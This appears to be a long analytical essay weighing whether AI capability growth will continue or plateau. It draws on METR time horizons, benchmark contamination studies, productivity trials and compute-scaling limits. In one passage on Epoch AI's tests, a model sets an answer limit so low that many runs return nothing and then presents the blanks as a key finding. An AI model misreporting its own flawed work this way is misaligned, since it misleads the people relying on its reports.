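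Scores on single benchmarks level off only because they can't exceed 100 percent. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a steady rise in capability produces an S-curve in the score. If capability rises by one unit a year and the benchmark's slope is 2, a model's score might go from 2 to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The yearly gain falls from 38 points to 10, although capability keeps rising at the same rate. Time horizons have no maximum. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates aren't used to estimate them, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth either.

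Lewis's objection about units applies as much to the claim that AI is hitting a wall as to the claim that it is improving exponentially.

### The argument that a plateau is near

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's results for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

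Ge and colleagues first fitted a single logistic curve to the models' time horizons. Its inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. They report that METR had tried the same kind of curve on its earlier data and put the inflection point far in the future. The two teams got very different dates from overlapping data, which illustrates how little the early points help to locate the inflection point.

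Their second model splits capability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without the training that produces reasoning models, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and the fit sets the constants γ₁ and γ₂. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because they think reasoning requires a strong base model and substantially boosts what that model can do.

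In the fitted version, base capability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove early growth until they became too expensive. Improvements in reasoning then kept overall capability rising, but they would level off too.

Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of any number of logistic (S-shaped) curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, keeps growing as the curves flatten one by one, and levels off only after the last inflection point. For example, if capability is the product of three components, each of which doubles every year until it flattens, then capability grows eightfold a year at first, fourfold after one component flattens, twofold after the second does, and stops growing after the third. With only a few noisy measurements,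 most of that rise could look exponential.

If this is right, growth can continue only while new components keep arriving. Ge and colleagues regard METR's trend as a prediction that this will happen. They accept that the extrapolation is sensible, because breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but say that nothing guarantees more.

The theorem describes growth that slows in steps, but METR's time horizons began to double faster around 2024. The fitted model can account for this speedup because its reasoning term adds nothing until reasoning models appear. Epoch AI's evidence of a jump when those models arrived matches this part of the model well.

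### How much the curve fitting proves

The single logistic curve fits closely partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They squared the difference between the predicted and actual horizon in units of time, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve predicts 8 minutes for GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. If it is 20 percent too high for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 137 minutes, the squared error is about 750. The newest models therefore dominate the fit, and the several years of steady doubling before them hardly affect it. With logarithms, the squared error for GPT-4 would be about 14 times the one for GPT-5.

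Ge and colleagues compared five curves in this way:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, each a flexible spline | 512 |
| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,875 |

The errors in the table can't rank the theories, because the team fitted the curves to different targets. It fitted the two-part models to predict success on individual tasks, METR's exponential to minimize errors in log time, and the single logistic curve to minimize the error shown in the table, which gave the single curve a large advantage. This is why the last curve's error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential, even though the last curve can come arbitrarily close to that exponential if its reasoning term is small enough.

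All five curves were also tested on the same data used to fit them, so the comparison doesn't show how well they predict new models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Later models passed the implied ceiling

The single logistic curve can be tested against later models, because its ceiling must be twice its value on June 6, 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the best models on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on June 6, so the ceiling should be about 3.4 hours.

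| Model | Time horizon | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours (one working week) | 12 times |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, so a model had probably passed the ceiling before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared in February.

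The comparison is inexact because METR (2026) revised its tasks that January and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or more. But the gap is too large for the revision to explain. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above 3.4 hours. Errors in human completion times, which ErnestScribbler examined, would not explain the gap either if they affected every model equally, because they would also move the ceiling.

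The two-part model allows more growth, but its fitted version also has a limit. On June 6, 2026, reasoning would be at half its ceiling, so its contribution could at most double. Base capability would be past its halfway point, so its contribution would grow by less than a factor of two. Under this fit, the final horizon must therefore be less than four times the horizon on that date.

Ge and colleagues report that this two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months, METR's original rate, gives roughly 7 hours by then, so the two-part model should level off below 28 hours. GPT-6 Astra appears to have passed that level too. This is weaker evidence than the failure of the single curve, because METR had to estimate how long its newest and longest tasks take people.

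METR's original exponential trend was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's horizon and doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 10 hours by November 2026, a quarter of what METR measured. Ge and colleagues were right that the old trend was fragile, but it failed because growth sped up.

None of this refutes the general idea of stacked S-curves. Someone can refit the two-part model to the new data by moving the inflection point for reasoning later or adding a third component. But if the plateau can always be moved later, the theory makes no prediction until someone fixes a date for it. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic also found no strong diminishing returns.

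Nguyen and Fithian also warn that very long tasks may not get harder as they get longer. If so, small gains in ability would look large on this scale, and a plateau could go unnoticed.

### How long other technologies kept improving

Since curve fitting can't date the end of the growth, the record of other technologies is a useful second source. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and milk. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

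log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the shock is each year's good or bad luck. Suppose a product costs $100 and its cost usually falls 10 percent a year. A lucky year brings the cost down to $80 instead of the expected $90. A forecast that assumes a return to the old trend line is $81 for the following year. The random walk treats the lucky gain as permanent, so the usual 10 percent fall starts from $80 and the forecast is $72.

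Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data. From various past dates, they estimated the drift using only the previous six years of data, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

They expected errors to grow with distance for two reasons. Shocks pile up over time, and any mistake in the estimated drift repeats every year. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the formula is:

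expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Squared errors are measured in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times a normal yearly shock after one year, 4.5 times after five years, 8 times after ten and 14 times after twenty. Real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version of the theory predicts, because good years tended to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicts.

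One forecast extrapolated solar panel prices from 33 years of changes, which averaged a fall of about 10 percent a year. Its central estimate was that panels would cost about 80 percent less in 2030 than in 2013, but it also gave a 5 percent chance that they would cost at least as much as in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate when they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that each technology's rate of improvement was fairly stable. The national growth rates that Pritchett and Summers studied were much less persistent. But technology costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast many years ahead, and there is some evidence that this bias is real beyond 11 years.

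However, the sample is biased toward technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. The test might therefore leave out a technology that improved for six years and then got worse, which is the case AI skeptics have in mind.

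### From unit costs to AI capability

A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same amount of energy in any decade, so its cost is easy to compare over time. Farmer and Lafond warn that other units are less stable, since a television set today is much better than an old one. AI capability is even harder to compare, because researchers disagree about which unit to use. The closest match to Farmer and Lafond's data would be the cost of getting a fixed task done by AI, which could keep falling even if the best models stopped improving.

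AI is also improving faster than any technology Farmer and Lafond tested. Their fastest was DNA sequencing, where the same money bought about 2.3 times as much each year. METR's time horizons grew about 3.3 times a year even on the original, slower trend. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a reason to expect AI's progress to be uneven. Their results support a forecast of continued improvement over the next year or two much better than one for the 2040s, especially as METR's record goes back only to 2019.

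A trend over time also leaves out what causes it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on such trends with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The errors of the two methods were highly correlated. This is expected when production grows exponentially, because production then doubles at regular intervals and both methods give the same forecast.

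The forecasts differ once production stops growing. A factory that has made a million units and keeps making a million a year needs one year to double its total output, two more to double it again and four more to double it a third time, so its costs fall more and more slowly. If AI progress depends in the same way on ever more compute, power and data, a limit on any of them could slow it without any earlier sign in METR's chart.

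## Do the measured gains carry over to real work?

METR's chart may also overstate what AI can do today, because its tasks are tests, not jobs. Someone who expects AI to revert to the mean can accept that scores have risen but argue that part of the rise comes from how people test models, and that performance drops on work developers did not prepare the models for. This is the best version of the reversion claim because it doesn't require progress to plateau or interest to fade, and there is good evidence for part of it.

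### Three ways a score can come out too high

Test questions can leak into training data. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix bugs reported in well-known open-source software, and the real fixes are on the internet. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the description of a bug, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76 percent on SWE-bench problems but 53 percent on software outside the benchmark, which suggests that the models partly remembered the answers.

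*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harder problems, some of them from code that companies had never published. GPT-5 solved 23.1 percent of the problems from public code and 14.9 percent of those from private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 and 17.8 percent. The models' scores were roughly a fifth to a third lower on private code, though those problems may simply have been harder.

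In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the most popular version of SWE-bench after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. It also checked problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

A developer can also tune a model to a popular test without leaking any answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its tasks. Only six tasks in an early version took between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests, so extra training on such contests could have raised a model's time horizon. METR has since added many long tasks, which makes this harder. Epoch AI's latest reviews of other benchmarks rated one as verified and three as flawed, and reached no verdict on four more because there was too little information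 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Finally, publishing only the luckiest of many versions can add several points. Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true success rate of 70 percent, and each takes a test of 500 questions. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its luck, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The best of twenty independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true rate of 70 percent, so the top-scoring version would get about 74 percent. Its expected score on new questions would still be 70 percent. On a test of only 100 questions, the best score would exceed the true rate by between 8 and 9 points on average. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so the actual difference is usually smaller.

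In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, before releasing Llama 4. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

Leaks, tuning and luck all raise scores, but they can't explain why scores keep rising unless their effect grows every year. The same is true of errors in METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans.

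In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether gains on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, carry over to new photographs. They collected the new photographs using the original method, and the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. But the gains carried over, since a model that beat another by one point on the old photographs tended to beat it by more than one point on the new ones.

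### What AI companies see in their own work

OpenAI's researchers delegate much of their work to coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

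Success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to watch a training run for problems but only 25 percent of requests to write the code that runs finished models.

For its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI relied partly on an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably overstates the agents' performance, because they do best at work with a clear right answer. In that report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI revised its method for the November figures, which count only unaided successes.

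OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise even with the same model if they stopped delegating tasks it would probably fail, but it would understate the models' improvement if they started delegating harder tasks. The September report describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which is some evidence that the tasks got harder, but nobody has measured the net effect of the two changes.

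The researchers have mixed opinions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

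Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure includes changes in which the person corrected only one line, so it is not a failure rate. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "led" work if it completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. The three companies use different measures, so their figures can't be compared, but all three still depend on people for most of this work.

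### Is real work behind the tests, or falling further behind?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks these data discredit the best-known forecasts of AI progress. He uses models' ECI scores to calculate the time horizons at 80 percent success that METR's chart predicts, and finds that they are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the horizons forecast in AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon overtakes people, the ratios are 111 and 114.

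Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI of September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months and the ratio stays constant, AI's performance on real work is about 20 months behind its performance on the tests but improves just as fast. If the ratio keeps growing, the tests also exaggerate the pace of progress. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

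OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula can draw a curve through the two rates for each month, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two bands) stand for the task lengths:

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
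| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months, which is only a little slower than on METR's chart. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved. Agents apparently got much better at long tasks they used to fail, without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks it is based on, but 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies.

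Naam is right about the level, which is far lower inside OpenAI than on the tests. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks is 18 times the October figure. Naam is also right about growth at 80 percent reliability, but at 50 percent, growth inside OpenAI looks much like growth on the tests.

One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong index. This has some merit, because he converted his 26.7 hours from ECI scores and METR did not measure it. Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only about a twelfth of its 50 percent horizon. If the same fraction holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80 percent horizon would be three or four hours, and the gap with OpenAI's internal figure would be closer to 17-fold than 133-fold, which is still large.

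METR also bases its human times on experts who are new to the project, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code. The same job would count as a longer task on METR's scale, so this difference in measurement may explain some of the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, but closing a 33-fold gap would take a lead of about 20 months, and OpenAI's best public model roughly ties Anthropic's on the ECI. Naam complains that Anthropic has published no comparable data, so outsiders can't check directly.

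Critics also point out that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make a bad idea work, and no person could do it either. METR's tasks are meant to have solutions. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach the 80 percent threshold. But impossible tasks can't account for most of the gap. If exactly a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the curve for the rest would give an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, less than a threefold change.

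### Work that needs judgment

Naam attributes much of the gap to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Benchmarks tend to use clear-cut problems that a computer can grade, and models improve most at these because developers can automatically reward correct answers in training.

METR's November 2026 update therefore included tasks that people had to judge. In one, METR's researchers scored models' designs for new tests of AI. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This improvement is harder to quantify, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

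In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

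The mistakes were often failures of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, even though it had many examples to copy.

Newer models have also fallen short of the employee standard. In November, Hong again tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met it (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

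A model can meet 65 percent of a job's requirements and still rarely complete the whole job. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If it meets each requirement 65 percent of the time, it meets all ten in about 1 percent of attempts. Its success rate on the whole task rises to 35 percent if it meets each requirement 90 percent of the time, and to 90 percent if it meets each one 99 percent of the time. Steady improvement can therefore look to an employer like almost no progress for years, followed by a sudden jump.

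Epoch AI has already seen one such jump. It removed a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered also lowers the average score, so comparing successive versions of the evaluation could understate progress.

### Results that testing can't inflate

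A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes how one of the company's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The model proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds, and a computer checked the proof line by line. In November 2026, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

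Hidden help from people is still possible. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the model, but not whether the proof is correct.

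AI also produces faulty mathematics, so checking matters. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large batch of results on October 6, 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with versions that a computer could check, and those deserve much more trust than a written argument alone. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's AI used the same technique to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was more careful translation than discovery.

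There are similar results in science. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a laboratory make 322 proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped design, and that 35 of them (11 percent) attached to their targets. The laboratory test measures a physical result, whatever the model read in training. But to judge how impressive 11 percent is, we would need to know the success rate of specialized design software on the same targets.

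AI can solve problems that defeated mathematicians for generations and still fail most requests to write a certain kind of code, partly because only one attempt at a proof needs to succeed. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, and the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.999^10,000 is more than 99.99 percent), and the computer would discard the failures.

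Picking the best of many attempts inflates a benchmark score, but it is a good way to work in mathematics, where a checker can identify a correct proof. Most office work has no such checker, so someone has to read all the attempts to find the good one, and that may take longer than doing the job. The proofs therefore show that AI's gains are not only an artifact of testing, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well AI will do ordinary tasks.

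### Trials of AI at work

Randomized trials give the best evidence on whether AI makes people more productive, because chance decides who uses it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers who used a code-suggesting assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

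By contrast, a trial by METR in early 2025 found that AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Their misjudgment is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them, including the one at OpenAI.

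The trials differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Experts working on familiar code have less to gain from suggestions, and a count of completed tasks doesn't measure their size. The trials also tested old tools. The first group used assistants from 2022 and 2023, and METR's programmers mostly used models that could complete tasks of about an hour rather than a week.

METR repeated its experiment with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, but the estimates probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they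 didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

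## What drives the gains, and can the drivers keep growing?

AI tools that help programmers may also be speeding up AI development. If so, they add to four older causes of progress: more compute for training, better methods, practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and more compute for each answer. The trends can continue only while enough of these causes keep growing.

### Each further gain costs a multiple of the last

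In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. Such fast growth is necessary because extra compute has sharply diminishing returns. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes. Their results imply a power law:

error = floor + k/C^a

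The error measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. No model can get below the floor, because language is partly unpredictable. C is training compute, k is a constant, and a is about 0.15 when developers balance the size of the model against the amount of text. Cutting the avoidable part of the error by 10 percent therefore takes (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), or about twice as much compute. If the first training run costs $100 million and the price of compute stays the same, the costs rise like this:

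| Compute | Cost of the run | Avoidable error left |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | $100 million | 100% |
| 2× | $200 million | 90% |
| 4× | $400 million | 81% |
| 8× | $800 million | 73% |
| 100× | $10 billion | 50% |
| 1,000× | $100 billion | 35% |

The table shows why steady progress has needed exponential growth in compute. The avoidable prediction error falls by 19 percent a year if compute grows fourfold each year, but by only 10 percent if compute doubles. Prediction error is not the same as capability, so the table doesn't show how many tasks a model will complete.

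### Better methods and checkable rewards

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an almost threefold gain in efficiency each year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

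Each year, methods get three times better and training compute grows fourfold, which together act like 12 times the compute. Under the power law above, that cuts the avoidable error by 31 percent a year. Better methods alone would cut it by 15 percent, so if training compute stopped growing, progress could continue at a little under half its current pace.

It might slow more than that, because some methods help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gains it could explain to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so part of what looks like independent progress in methods came from building bigger models.

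The newest major method is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model attempts a math or programming problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent speed-up in the ECI's growth to April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on this kind of training.

Compute for reinforcement learning at first grew much faster than total training compute because it started as a tiny share of that total. If it begins at 1 percent of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share passes 15 percent after three years and reaches 98 percent after five. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total.

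That point may be close. According to a chart xAI presented in July 2025, Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's November update, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet.

Developers can also improve results by using more compute on each answer. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of steps, and a team of agents can try many approaches at once. Unlike training, this costs money every time someone asks a question.

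Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that spending at the 90th percentile had doubled in about five weeks. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in a year. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the listed price, as dprkay assumes, only a few more doublings are affordable.

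### When physical limits would bind

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The last column shows when a training run would reach each limit if training compute grew fourfold every year from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

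| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (calculations) | Compared with GPT-4 | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 times | Late 2029 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 45,000 times | Late 2030 |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 times | Mid-2031 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.5 million times | Mid-2033 |

The dates are rough because the estimates for power, chips and data have wide ranges, and the later dates assume that nobody adds capacity after 2030. With fivefold yearly growth, training would reach the power limit about a year earlier.

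More recent evidence also shows that power and chips are the most immediate problems. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Growth is limited by delays in grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply.

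Electricity use that doubles in five years grows about 15 percent a year, far more slowly than training compute. The electricity used by the largest training run can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Over a full year, that run would use about 35 to 140 terawatt-hours, or 4 to 14 percent of all the electricity the agency expects data centers to use. After a few more years of the same growth, the largest run would use all of it.

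Reaching the power limit would slow compute growth without stopping it. Epoch AI has found that leading chips do about 40 percent more calculation per unit of energy each year. With 15 percent more electricity each year as well, training compute could grow by about 60 percent a year. Added compute would then reduce the avoidable error by about 7 percent a year, instead of 19 percent.

Training data is a more flexible limit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and projects that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model learns from its own attempts. But it works best where a computer can check the result, so a shortage of text may matter more for work that needs judgment.

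Money may run short before electricity does. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the largest runs would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and $80 billion in 2032, which only investors who expected enormous returns would pay.

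AI companies acknowledge these limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the connections between chips among the things that could stall progress, though the company considers a stall unlikely. The main reason to expect progress to continue anyway is that AI might find better methods faster than people can.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the pace of model improvement has about doubled, with a range of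 1.3 to 3 times, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

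METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted information that it said could help other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge how long the speed-up can last. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

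### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Researchers' work affects only part of progress. Suppose growing compute and better methods each add one unit of capability a year. To double the total to four units while compute still adds one, better methods must add three, so they must arrive three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

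The second step is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of discovery takes 2² = 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. That gives her range of fourfold to ninefold.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new one takes more work. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

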